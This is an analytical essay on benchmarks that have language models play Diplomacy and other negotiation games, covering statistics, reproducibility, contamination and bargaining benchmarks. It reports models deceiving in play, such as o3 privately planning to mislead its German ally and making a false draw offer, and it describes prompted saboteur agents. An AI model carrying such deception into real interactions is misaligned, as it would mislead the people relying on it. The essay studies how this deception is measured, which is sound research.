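1. Draw eight games at random from the eight played, allowing repeats. If the draw includes the third game twice, all its promises count twice.
2. Calculate the share of broken promises in this new set.
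3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Even this interval tends to be too narrow, because eight games may not include the more unusual ways a game can go. The small sample also weakens the finding that Kimi-K2's rate of broken promises varied less from game to game than the other three models' rates. The true spread could plausibly be twice the observed one.

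Duffy and colleagues plot success rates in the persuasion test with Wilson intervals, a standard measure of uncertainty that assumes independent trials. Turkey tried to win over six powers in each of 20 trials, which gives 120 responses. But the six powers shared a board and could all read Turkey's public messages, so only the 20 trials are independent. It isn't clear whether the intervals were calculated from 20 trials or 120 responses. For a method that never worked, the interval would extend from 0 to 16% with 20 trials, but only to 3% with 120.

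Turns within a game aren't independent either. Duffy and colleagues scored the aggressiveness of messages with a small emotion classifier. For three of the four models tested, more aggressive messages went with worse relationships, with correlations of −0.75 to −0.93. But relationships usually worsen as a power grows, and some models also become more aggressive during a game. Two quantities that both drift steadily will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. A better test would check whether, among different games in the same year, those with unusually harsh messages also had unusually bad relationships.

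### Why an exact repeat is so difficult

Diplomacy has no dice, so a game would repeat exactly if every player gave the same answers. If all seven powers survive to 1925, a game has 50 movement phases. Each player gives at least four answers per phase, three for negotiation and one for orders, so the seven players give at least 1,400 in total. Even if each answer had a 99.9% chance of being identical, the whole game would repeat only about a quarter of the time.

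Language models normally choose their next token partly at random. At a temperature of zero, they always choose the most likely token, but the output can still vary. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of additions can change the last digits of a result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions inside the model. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and all the text after it may change too.

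Results from commercial models may also be hard to repeat, because a provider can update the software behind a model without changing its name, and a short name such as "o3" may later point to a newer version. OpenAI keeps o3's full reasoning private, so researchers can't tell why it chose its orders, even from complete game logs.

Several companies may host the same open-weight model, using different hardware or numerical precision. Duffy and colleagues thank OpenRouter, which passes requests to such companies, for credits. Two of their games with Kimi-K2 could therefore have run on different systems unless they fixed the provider.

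Eventually, the company withdraws the model. Four of the 12 models in the ranking have no public weights, and all four have shutdown dates in late 2026:

- OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 23 October for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano.
- OpenAI gives 11 December for o3.
- Google's listed date for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 16 October, according to users on its developer forum. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, several reported losing access before then.

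OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated access to a model after it is shut down. Otherwise, nobody outside these companies will be able to repeat the benchmark for these four models, including the one in first place. OpenAI recommends a replacement for each model it retires, but testing the replacement couldn't confirm the old model's result.

The judge in the promise study, GPT-4o, is also being retired. OpenAI lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for two versions and the earlier October date for a third. Duffy and colleagues identify the judge only as "gpt-4o", so readers can't tell which version they used.

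The other eight models in the ranking have downloadable weights, and so does Devstral-Small, so researchers can keep the six opponents unchanged and test new models against them for years.

### Repeating the numbers, the ranking or the conclusion

Researchers may want to check the calculations, see whether the ranking holds in new games, or test a conclusion about how models behave, but few need to repeat a game exactly. The three checks require different information.

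| Check | What researchers need to publish |
|---|---|
| The same numbers from the saved games | Complete logs with the models' original answers, all failed or restarted games, the rules for excluding games, and the analysis code |
| The same ranking from new games | Every prompt and setting, the exact version of the code, dated model names, the provider of each model, random seeds where they work, timeouts and invalid orders per model, and the score of every game |
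| The same conclusion about behavior | The judge's prompts and its label for each message, a sample labeled by people, and results with other prompts, judges and opponents |

Duffy and colleagues link to their code and a dataset of results, and the earlier version of their work prints the main prompts. Every also describes the prompts and code as open source. This is more than many studies of commercial models provide. But the code for Every's AI Diplomacy project comes with a warning that it is experimental and may change, so anyone repeating the benchmark needs the exact version that produced the results.

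Duffy and colleagues' published account of which models they tested is confusing. They mention 13 models in one place and 16 in another, then list 25, counting two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro separately. The score table has 12, including two that aren't on the list, Qwen3-30B and Gemma 3 12B. The list also has two releases of Qwen3-235B, and the table doesn't show which one scored 35.4. They describe the benchmarked models as "selected" without explaining how they chose them. If they left out models that timed out or kept crashing, the ranking would omit some of the failures users would most want to know about.

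The 12 scores in the table reproduce the reported correlation of 0.65 with Chatbot Arena ratings, but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of the whole ranking. The closest thing is Yan and colleagues' test of an untrained Qwen3 model, which averaged 38.2 with the ordinary prompt, compared with 35.4 for Qwen3-235B in the ranking. If the model and conditions were the same, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so the two experiments probably differed in some way, such as the release of the model, the prompt or the opponents. An extra 2.8 points would bring Qwen3-235B level with Llama 3.3 70B in sixth place.

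A conclusion about behavior can hold up even when a ranking doesn't. For example, o3 and Kimi-K2 could swap places in new games while Kimi-K2 still broke more of its defense and neutrality promises than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Conversely, anyone with the logs could confirm o3's scores with and without press, but that wouldn't support the theory that its friendships held it back.

Saved messages remain useful after a model is no longer available. If the logs are complete, researchers can relabel the old promises with an open-weight judge instead of GPT-4o and see whether the betrayal rates change. They can also test general claims on newer models, such as the claim that models break promises of support more often than promises of neutrality.

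## Public AI Diplomacy contests and leaderboards as evidence

Most people who know that language models play Diplomacy probably learned it from the Twitch stream of AI Diplomacy, a series of games between leading models. Every launched the series on 5 June 2025 and released the code. Two claims about the games spread widely: that OpenAI's o3 won by deceiving the other players, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. Both claims rest mostly on a few striking episodes. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier and are several generations behind those of late 2026.

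### What viewers saw

Seven models played at a time, out of the 18 that Every listed. Duffy wanted to know whether models designed as faithful assistants would keep their word while competing, and he wanted the test to be enjoyable for people outside AI. By Every's count, 50,000 people watched live. The project published the models' private diaries along with their messages, so people could compare what a model told an ally with what it wrote in its diary.

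Four of the episodes that made o3's reputation come from Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025), a newsletter sent out the day after the launch, and Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), a press report on Duffy's article:

- As Italy, o3 kept up different false stories for different players for more than 40 game years. It told Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they were allies while it plotted Germany's downfall.
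- When Gemini 2.5 Pro looked close to winning, o3 led a coalition to stop Germany, secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then won the game itself.
- o3 wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany, again played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was ready to "exploit German collapse".
- o3 persuaded a Claude model to abandon its alliance with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the hope of a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won.

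All four episodes involve o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini plays Germany in at least three of them, so they may well come from the same game. If so, they are good evidence of one elaborate deception, but they don't show that o3 deceived other players regularly.

### How many games there were

The accounts disagree about the number of games, and they leave out most of what a reader would need to compare the models.

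| Detail | What the launch accounts and press reports contain |
|---|---|
| Number of games | "Countless" on Product Hunt, "dozens" in Every's newsletter, 15 in Firstpost |
| Wins | o3 far ahead and at least one win for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no full count |
| Games per model | No figures |
| Countries | Named for a few episodes, with no schedule |
| Prompts | Open code, which may have changed since |
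| Choice of quoted messages | No stated method |

None of these accounts explains why the counts differ. They could all be right if the team ran dozens of games and Duffy's article covered only 15, in which case it would matter how he chose the 15.

Fifteen games have 105 seats, an average of fewer than six games for each of the 18 models. The number probably varied widely between models, because a team that wants an exciting stream has good reason to bring back the models that play dramatically.

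A count of wins would mean little without the number of games each model played. If o3 won five of 15 games, that could be luck, since a given player among seven equally good ones would win five or more about 5% of the time. If o3 won five of only six games, the probability of doing at least that well by luck would be about 1 in 3,000. Complete logs of the June games would show how many games each model played.

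The country a model plays also affects its results. CICERO did much better as France than as Russia, so a model that often played France would have had an advantage unrelated to its honesty.

### Whether o3 won by deceit

In their launch post on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, AI Diplomacy's makers called o3 a "master manipulator" that lied and backstabbed its way to victory. That description combines several claims that each need different evidence.

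| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| o3 can plan and carry out a deception | One transcript with the plan, the message and the orders | Good, if the logs match the published descriptions |
| o3 deceives often | The share of its promises it breaks over many games | No published rate |
| o3 deceives more than Claude Opus 4 | Both models in the same seats against the same opponents | No published comparison |
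| Deceit won o3 its games | The same positions played with and without deceit | Anecdotes |

The diary entry is the strongest evidence because it records an intention, which rules out most innocent explanations. One clear case is enough to show that a model can do this.

A screenshot of a model plotting betrayal doesn't show how often that model betrays other players. One of Every's screenshots shows the diaries of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as they plot to betray each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash later had the lowest betrayal rate of the four models whose promises Duffy and colleagues tracked, so the screenshot alone would have been misleading. The tracking didn't include o3 or Claude, so it can't show how often they betray.

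It's also possible that o3 won mainly through its moves. In the later benchmark it beat Kimi-K2 by a clear margin in games without messages, so it evidently plays the board well. Its false offer of a four-way draw is the best evidence that deceit helped, since o3 gained a partner that way and then won. But o3 might have won without the offer. To find out, researchers could replay the game from that turn several times, telling o3 to make only sincere offers, and play each game to the end.

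The benchmark is the more careful study, but its games stop in 1925, so it couldn't have captured the longest of these deceptions. In the showcase, o3 maintained a false alliance with Germany for more than 40 game years.

### Whether Claude refused to betray

The makers wrote on Product Hunt that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone—even when losing". Duffy was more cautious in his article, writing that Claude "often" chose peace over victory. Most press reports repeated the stronger claim.

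Showing that a model never does something requires many games in which it could have done it. If Claude Opus 4 played six games and betrayed nobody, its true betrayal rate could still be as high as 39% of games, since a model with that rate would play six games without a betrayal about 5% of the time.

The story of the four-way draw also counts against the claim. Claude began as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro and then joined o3 against it, although people retell the story as one about Claude's innocence. Firstpost doesn't specify which Claude model it was or what it had promised Gemini, so the model may not have been Opus 4 and may not have broken its word. Even so, at least one Claude model abandoned an ally for the prospect of peace.

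Duffy and colleagues report that models' relationships with the other powers generally worsened steeply as the models gained supply centers, and they single out Claude Opus 4 as an exception. This fits a player that others trust. However, o3, which has a reputation for betrayal, also stayed popular as it grew, so good relationships don't show whether a model is a loyal ally or a convincing liar.

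Claude models look less innocent in some other games. *Shall we play a game?*, a King's College London essay on crisis simulations with language models, describes Claude as "savvy and flexible" in earlier game-theory experiments. Those experiments didn't involve Diplomacy, but they make it harder to treat pacifism as a fixed trait of Claude models.

### How the stories grew

Several reports drew general lessons from the episodes. Tech Newsday's *Artificial Intellience Models Play Global Conflict and Diplomacy* (2025) concluded from Claude's games that honesty makes a model less competitive in adversarial settings. The controlled results don't fit this conclusion well. A version of Claude Sonnet 4 came first in Every's comparison with the basic prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the lowest betrayal rate, came third in the published benchmark. Both played against weak opponents, so honesty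 may still be a disadvantage against strong ones, but the showcase could not measure this.

Other writers attributed personalities to the models. In *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play*, Lacort and Alfaro describe Claude Opus 4 as a self-destructive pacifist and connect each model's style to the values of its creators. They also compare the experiment to a Rorschach test, warning that people project human motives onto the models. Firstpost likened DeepSeek's R1 to China's "wolf warrior" diplomats because the model had opened one game with the threat "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight."

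According to Every's newsletter, R1 tended to change its personality depending on which country it was playing. This undermines this reading, since its theatrical style may have come partly from the role. Duffy calls the threat unprompted, and presumably nobody asked for that particular message. But the standard prompt in the later benchmark told models to expand aggressively, and the showcase may have used a similar prompt. The threat also wasn't a lie if R1 went on to attack the fleet.

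A striking line may be one of tens of thousands of messages. If each of seven models can send up to five messages per negotiation phase, a game lasting 40 game years could contain up to 2,800 messages, and 15 such games could contain 42,000. If only one message in a thousand were a memorable threat, a journalist would still have about 40 to choose from.

### The prompting contest

In August 2025, Every announced a follow-up called Battle of the Bots, planned for September, with $1,000 in prizes for people who could prompt an agent to win. No results seem to be public.

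If all entrants use the same model, a contest like this compares prompts, as Cogplomacy does. If entrants choose their own models, readers can't tell from the results whether an entrant did well because of its prompt or its model, unless the organizers also run each prompt on several models.

### Diplomacy Arena

A later table, CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, looks more like a proper ranking. It lists 15 models, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro first at 60%, o3 and Grok 4 Fast at 58%, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 57%, and the small model AFM-4.5B last at 31%. CodeSOTA, which builds private training environments for AI developers, collected the figures from elsewhere and describes them only as the best public result for each entry, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original leaderboard is hard to trace, and the page has no explanation of what the percentage measures.

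The numbers themselves rule out one meaning. If the models played each other and the percentage were the share of games won, the average couldn't exceed an even share of 14.3%. The 15 scores average 49.5%. At least three other meanings are possible:

- The percentage could be the share of games won against much weaker opponents.
- It could be the number of supply centers as a share of the 18 needed to win. Gemini 3 Pro would then average 10.8 centers and the whole list 8.9. An average power holds 4.9, so this also requires weak opponents.
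- It could be the share of rivals that a model finishes ahead of. In games among these models, the average would be 50% if they all played equally often.

The last meaning fits the average best, though that could be a coincidence. Under that reading, Gemini 3 Pro finishes ahead of 3.6 of its six rivals on average and Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of 3.4, a very small difference. If the percentage is a win rate instead, reliably telling 60% from 57% would take roughly 4,200 games per model. The table doesn't include the number of games or a margin of error.

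Taking each entry's best result also favors models tested more often, since they get more chances at a lucky score. The entry "GPT-5-Minimal" presumably refers to GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, so its seventh place may not reflect how well GPT-5 can play.

The table does have one encouraging feature. Five of its models also appear in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, and both put them in almost the same order:

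| Model | Benchmark game score | Diplomacy Arena |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 58% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 57% |
| o4-mini | 39.1 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 | 38% |

The two tables rank the five models in the same order, except that Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash swap places. Two random orderings of five models would agree at least this closely about one time in 24. This suggests that both tables reflect some real difference between the models, unless they share games or a harness, which would lead them to agree anyway. The difference could be in writing good orders, general ability or negotiation.

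Neither table includes a model released in 2026. The newest models in Diplomacy Arena, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, came out in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash also led the chess ratings in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, an update on its public contest. Chess involves no negotiation, so those ratings can't substitute for the missing Diplomacy results.

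### What the showcase led to

The showcase made the models' behavior easy to inspect. Researchers can read a diary entry beside a friendly message and find something specific to test, while a score of 41.2 doesn't show how o3 treats its allies. Several later experiments examine questions the public games raised, including how often models break promises and whether friendship holds o3 back.

The project also attracted people able to do that work. Besides Paech, the makers thank many others, including the team behind TextArena, a collection of text games for language models. Duffy and colleagues presented their harness at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and then published a peer-reviewed paper on it at AAAI with co-authors from Oxford and Oracle. Yan and colleagues later used the harness to train a model.

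According to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games*, Duffy and his co-founder Tyler Marques turned AI Diplomacy into a company, Good Start Labs, which uses games to produce training data for leading AI companies. Some of its investors work at those companies. The founders therefore benefit if people believe that games reveal and improve what models can do. This incentive is a good reason to want the full logs and an independent replication, though it doesn't make their results wrong.

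Duffy argued in his launch article that AI companies optimize for whatever benchmarks become popular. He wrote that even if a model succeeds only 10% of the time, developers can train the next one on the successful attempts. If they do this with Diplomacy, a newer model's higher score may partly reflect practice at that game.

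## What models may already know about Diplomacy

A model can get better at Diplomacy from text about the game as well as from deliberate practice. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, and people have been writing about Diplomacy since 1959. Researchers use the term contamination for training material that helps a model on a test. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer what a model was trained on from how it behaves.

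### What is in print and online

A model could have read many kinds of text about Diplomacy:

- The rules, with worked examples of difficult orders.
- Strategy articles. Hobby magazines printed them for decades, and some are now online. *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark in which language models negotiate over trade, cites an article by Calhamer from one such archive, which has a section on strategy and tactics.
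- Books. Richard Sharp's *The Game of Diplomacy* (1978) has a chapter on each country, advice on which countries should ally, and named plans such as Austria's "Hedgehog".
- Game records. The files described in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* contain the board, orders, results and messages for every phase.
- Messages whose senders marked their own lies. Researchers also use labeled conversations to test models. In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), a model reads what France and Germany wrote to each other in Winter 1902 and picks out the lies. A model that had seen the labels could simply remember the answers.
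- Since 2025, transcripts of models playing. Duffy and colleagues print threats and promises under the names of the models that wrote them, and press reports gave some of those models reputations.

The models in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark date from mid-2025, so most of them probably learned little from the transcripts. Models released in 2026 may have been trained on much of this material.

### Four kinds of knowledge

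| Kind of knowledge | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and map | Rumania is a supply center | Higher score |
| Opening theory | France can take Spain and Portugal in 1901 | Higher score, mainly through early gains |
| Human negotiation scripts | Offer a demilitarized zone | Mostly style |
| Reputations of named models | o3 lies and Claude keeps the peace | Mostly style and trust |

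Knowledge of the rules and map can distort a comparison between models, because a model that has memorized the map can be unaffected by the errors in Duffy and colleagues' board descriptions. Having this knowledge is hardly cheating, though, since human players have it too.

Some models clearly know more than the rules. An appendix to *Welfare Diplomacy* shows the reasoning of GPT-4, a 2023 model, as Italy in Spring 1901, before anyone had sent a message. GPT-4 expected France to take Spain and Portugal, Germany to take Denmark and Holland, and Russia to ally with Turkey. It could have worked out the French and German moves from the map, because those centers are close and unclaimed. The alliance is harder to work out from the map, because Russia and Turkey begin as neighbors with a sea to fight over, but Sharp recommended it to both countries. In Yao and colleagues' work, a model called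 this alliance the "Juggernaut", players' traditional name for it. Unless the prompt supplied the word, the model must have learned it from writing about the game.

Negotiation scripts mostly affect how a model sounds. They could raise its score if other players respond to them, for instance because everyone understands "DMZ" the same way. They could also distort measures of honesty. Sharp advised players to lie about the reasons for their moves but not about the moves themselves. A model that followed his advice would look honest in a count of broken promises, even if it often misled its neighbors about its reasons.

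Reputations can affect play only if a model knows, or thinks it knows, who is playing. Duffy and colleagues' prompts identify the other players by country, which limits the problem, although a model that knows its own name could still act according to its reputation. Researchers could test whether an opponent's reputation matters by telling a model that o3 is playing Russia when Devstral-Small is. If the model then trusts Russia less, the reason may be o3's reputation for lying or just its strength as a player. Repeating the test with the name of an equally strong model that has no reputation in Diplomacy would help separate these explanations.

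### Memorizing an opening without memorizing the game

Duffy and colleagues write that one of Diplomacy's advantages as a test is that it is "impossible to solve through pattern recognition or training data memorization." They later suggest that models hold their units too often, perhaps because their training data contained too little Diplomacy strategy. If so, more strategy text should improve play, and the score would partly measure what the model has read. The two statements are consistent only if "solve" means something close to perfect play, which a model doesn't need to raise its score.

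Their explanation for the holds is uncertain too. Changing the prompt alone cut Mistral-Small's holds by more than half. The model may already have been able to play actively and needed only encouragement, or the new prompts may have supplied the strategy that was missing from the training data, since they also ranked the possible actions and gave examples of support orders.

Nobody could memorize whole games of Diplomacy. If each power has only three sensible sets of orders per turn, the seven powers can combine them in 3^7 = 2,187 ways on the first turn and in about 4.8 million ways over two turns. The 125,261 games that FAIR collected for CICERO would cover each first-turn combination about 57 times on average, but they could include fewer than 3% of the two-turn sequences.

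The first turn, however, begins from the same position in every standard game, and a player only has to remember the orders for one country. Austria can order its three units to move or hold in 144 ways, not counting supports. In an example from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, SearchBot considered eight sets of orders for Austria. Before searching, it gave a 52% probability to one of them, in which the armies go to Galicia and Serbia and the fleet goes to Albania.

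Openings are even easier to use in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, because the tested model always plays France. Sharp thought France was well placed to take two centers, Spain and Portugal, almost at once. If France keeps them, they add two points to its game score, and only 2.2 points separate first place from fifth. Having read about this probably gives a model an advantage of less than two points, because it could also find both centers in the harness's list of the nearest unclaimed ones. Openings should matter more in short games, such as those in Yan and colleagues' training run.

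Published strategy advice seems to have changed the results of games between human players. In 1984, the hobby writer Richard Gee compared hundreds of published British games from before and after Sharp's book. After the book, France and Germany, the countries Sharp favored, joined Russia among the most frequent winners. Gee blamed the book, though other changes in the hobby could have contributed.

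General advice can also help in new positions. Sharp told players never to betray an ally who could recover, and a model can apply that rule on any board. Using such advice is fair if the test is of how well a model plays Diplomacy, but it counts as contamination if the test is of whether the model can work out strategy for itself.

Copying human theory can also hold a player back. Markus Zijlstra writes in Dharna and colleagues' collection that Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid, such as its use of German fleets. A model that followed only human theory would probably never try them.

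### Asking the model what it remembers

Nobody seems to have published a contamination test for Diplomacy or a similar negotiation game. Researchers have run related tests on other games, and several could be adapted.

The simplest test is a recall probe. Researchers could ask a model for the orders in a named opening without showing it the board, or give it the first few turns of an archived game and ask what happened next. Correct answers about openings would show that the model has read some theory, but not that it uses that theory during play.

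A good player can predict common moves in an archived game without having seen it, so researchers should compare a model's accuracy on games played before and after its training data ended. If the model predicts 45% of orders in the earlier games and 44% in the later ones, it has probably learned how people tend to play. If it predicts 70% and 44%, it has probably seen the earlier games. The later games might also be harder to predict, so researchers should check whether an older program such as DipNet does worse on them too.

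Messages are better than orders for testing whether a model has memorized past games, because their wording is much harder to guess. If a model can finish a long, unusual message word for word, memorization is by far the most likely explanation. Failing the test proves little, since a model may have learned a habit from text it can't recite.

### Renaming the provinces and powers

Researchers could keep the map's connections and replace every name, so that Paris becomes "Velm" and France becomes "the Orrin League". If a model plays much worse on the renamed map, it may have been relying on training data about the standard map.

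The new map is also harder to read. Even a model that has never read about Diplomacy can use ordinary geography to tell that Spain borders France, and invented names remove that help too. Random strings are even harder to keep track of. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tests models on games with names replaced by either random strings or dictionary words. A Diplomacy test could use both versions and first ask the model which provinces border each other. If it answers equally well on the original and renamed maps but plays worse on both renamed ones, difficulty reading the map is a less likely explanation for the worse play.

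If a model plays just as well when a game is disguised, contamination is still possible, because the model might recognize the game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguises tic-tac-toe in several ways, including as a game of choosing numbers that add up to 15. The models played about as well as before and often identified the hidden game from its rules. When they did, the researchers couldn't rule out that the models were using memorized positions or strategies. Diplomacy would be hard to disguise, since few other games have seven powers, 34 supply centers and support orders.

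Models can also recall a lot from a small clue. In six of Chan's games on the Warring States map, Claude Opus 4.6 received only the number and line diagram of each *I Ching* reading and supplied the names and meanings from its training data.

### Changing the map

A small change to the map can better reveal whether a model is relying on remembered openings. Suppose the prompt clearly states that Gascony is now a supply center and Portugal isn't. Portugal is a dead end, so France has little reason to go there without a center to capture. If French units still head for Portugal in 1901, the model is probably following a remembered opening. It may also have misread the prompt, so researchers should first ask it to list the centers. If it lists them correctly and still sends units to Portugal, that would be strong evidence of habit.

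Duffy and colleagues may have run a small version of this test by accident. Their printed example wrongly shows a supply center in Tyrolia. If the same error appeared during games, researchers could check the logs to see whether models playing Italy tried to capture that center. A model that ignored it may have known the real map, though another part of the prompt could have corrected the mistake.

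An entirely new map, such as the Warring States one, removes the known openings, but the familiar rules and general advice still apply. A model that ranks near the top on the standard map and near the bottom on several new ones may well be contaminated. One new map isn't enough, because it may be poorly described or happen to suit another model's style.

### Comparing 1901 with unfamiliar positions

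A chess study offers the best template for a fourth test. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for a move in 1,500 positions, a third of them familiar, a third less familiar and a third very strange. The table shows how often two models gave an illegal move at their lowest reasoning settings. Newer models have since surpassed both.

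| Type of position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen at least 1,000 times in a database of master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Reached after ten random moves by each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who fully understood them shouldn't make so many more illegal moves in strange ones. Opus's figures are less clear than Gemini's, because 14.4% of its answers weren't valid chess notation, and these make up nearly half of its errors.

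Weaker moves in unfamiliar positions are harder to interpret than illegal ones because those positions may also be more difficult. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned without human games, never made an illegal move, but its average loss per move still varied about 14-fold across the three types of position. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning had an average loss about 25 times as high in random positions as in familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

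A Diplomacy version could compare a model's play in Spring 1901 with its play in positions reached by several years of random legal orders. Each power should have the same number of units in both, because most models make more invalid orders as they gain units. Researchers could then use Critical State Analysis to replay each position many times. The model would probably be relying on familiar patterns if it wrote good orders in 1901 and poor ones in the random positions, while a program trained without human games did about equally well in both.

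The share of units that move would be a poor measure for this test. In Chan's control games, moves made up 54.2% of Han's orders early in the game and 37.5% late in the game, even though the map has no well-known openings to memorize. There may be more unclaimed territory worth moving into early in a game.

### Why a familiar game may be a poor test of deception

In *LieCraft*, a deception benchmark presented at AAAI, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on well-known games, including Diplomacy, because models may have memorized high-level strategies from the many guides online. Matthew Lyle Olson, the first author, also co-wrote the work that calls Diplomacy resistant to memorization. The two claims are compatible if a model can learn general strategies without memorizing whole games, but the *LieCraft* claim is the more useful warning for anyone interpreting a score.

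Olson and colleagues also object to the game setting. Game designers use the term "magic circle" for a space in which players suspend the normal social rules. A model that lies in Diplomacy may be imitating how people play, and its lies may reveal little about what it would do elsewhere. This objection is especially strong for Diplomacy, since Sharp told readers they would have to behave like a "complete 'cad'" to win.

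A new game, such as Olson and colleagues' *LieCraft*, helps more with memorized strategy than with the magic circle, because a model can tell that it is playing a game even if it has never seen that game. The protection against memorization may not last, since the code for *LieCraft* is public and future models may learn from it.

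## Bargaining games other than Diplomacy

Nobody can compute the best result a Diplomacy player could have reached, and a player with strong moves can win despite poor negotiation. Some researchers therefore use games without a board, in which three or more parties agree on a deal, divide a payoff or try to expose a liar. In many of these games, the software can calculate exactly what each outcome is worth to each party.

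### Deals with secret scores

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had language models negotiate over a building project, such as an airport. They adapted their main game from HarborCo, a role-play exercise for teaching negotiation, according to *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025).

Six parties negotiate over five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options, which total at most 100 points per deal, and a minimum score it will accept. One party is a company that proposes a project, and another party funds it.

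The company opens by proposing its ideal deal. Over the next 24 turns, one party at a time addresses the whole group and either supports an earlier deal or proposes a new one. The company then makes a final proposal, which passes if it meets the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the company and the funder. Each of those two therefore has a veto. The software checks the proposal against the parties' secret scores, so the parties don't vote.

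A smaller version with invented scores shows how a deal can leave out one party. Three parties must agree on the size of an airport and the compensation for nearby residents: a company, a ministry that would pay, and the residents themselves.

| | Company | Ministry | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large airport | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Small airport | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Low compensation | 40 | 50 | 0 |
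| High compensation | 15 | 20 | 50 |
| Minimum to accept | 50 | 60 | 55 |

Adding the scores gives the value of each of the four possible deals:

| Deal | Company | Ministry | Residents | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, high compensation | 75 | 70 | 60 | Everyone |
| Large, low compensation | 100 | 100 | 10 | Company and ministry |
| Small, low compensation | 70 | 80 | 50 | Company and ministry |
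| Small, high compensation | 45 | 50 | 100 | Residents |

If a deal needs agreement from only the company and the ministry, a large airport with low compensation passes and the residents get almost nothing. Its average score (70) is higher than that of the deal everyone can accept (68.3), so a researcher who looked only at the average would prefer it. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran the benchmark and added the lowest score of any party as a measure. On that measure, the deal everyone can accept scores 60 and the other deal scores 10.

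In the full game, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached a passing deal in 81% of runs, and in 33% it reached a deal that all six parties could accept. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, many generations behind those of late 2026. Only 55 of the 720 possible deals pass, so a random choice would succeed about 8% of the time. Twelve of those 55 (22%) are acceptable to all six parties, compared with about 41% of the passing deals that GPT-4 reached. GPT-4 therefore did somewhat more than get the five parties it needed to agree.

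### Greed, sabotage and a disputed ranking

Abdelnabi and colleagues then told some parties to be greedy, or told one party to sabotage the negotiation by isolating another.

| Instructions | Games with a passing deal |
|---|---|
| Everyone compromises | 81% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% |
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57% |
| Greedy company | 27% |
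| Saboteur chooses its own victim | 63% |
| Saboteur has an assigned victim | 58% |

With 20 games per condition, only the drop with a greedy company is too large to attribute to chance. Some of the drop in the saboteur's games may come from a stricter rule. In those games a deal had to satisfy all five of the other parties, whereas the ordinary game allows any one party except the company or funder to be left unsatisfied.

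The saboteur did best when its interests matched those of the company and the funder. The three could then act as a coalition to push through terms that hurt the victim, whose score in the final deal fell. However, the saboteur's instructions had suggested this tactic.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues confirmed that greedy and hostile agents harm the group. They didn't find support for using the benchmark to compare models, because models' results varied too much from game to game. GPT-4's success rate also ranged from 15% to 81% depending on which reasoning steps the prompt asked for, and Abdelnabi and colleagues tested most of the other models with the prompt that worked best for GPT-4.

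The scoring code also had two errors that can inflate the success rate. It lowered the company's minimum by 10 points, and it used the company's last readable proposal when the final one was garbled. The benchmark also counted how often models revealed their secret scores, but most of the leaks in the rerun happened because the software published a model's private notes when the model left out a formatting tag.

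### Knowing the saboteur and still failing to agree

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which five parties take turns proposing deals for up to 15 rounds. The first deal to get four votes becomes final. One party secretly wants no agreement, but every game contains a deal that meets the minimums of the four honest parties, so they can always succeed without the saboteur.

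The models are mostly small, fast ones from 2025 and 2026, weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Each row of the table covers 200 games.

| Model | Games with a deal | Deals in which a party accepted less than its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0% | 0% |
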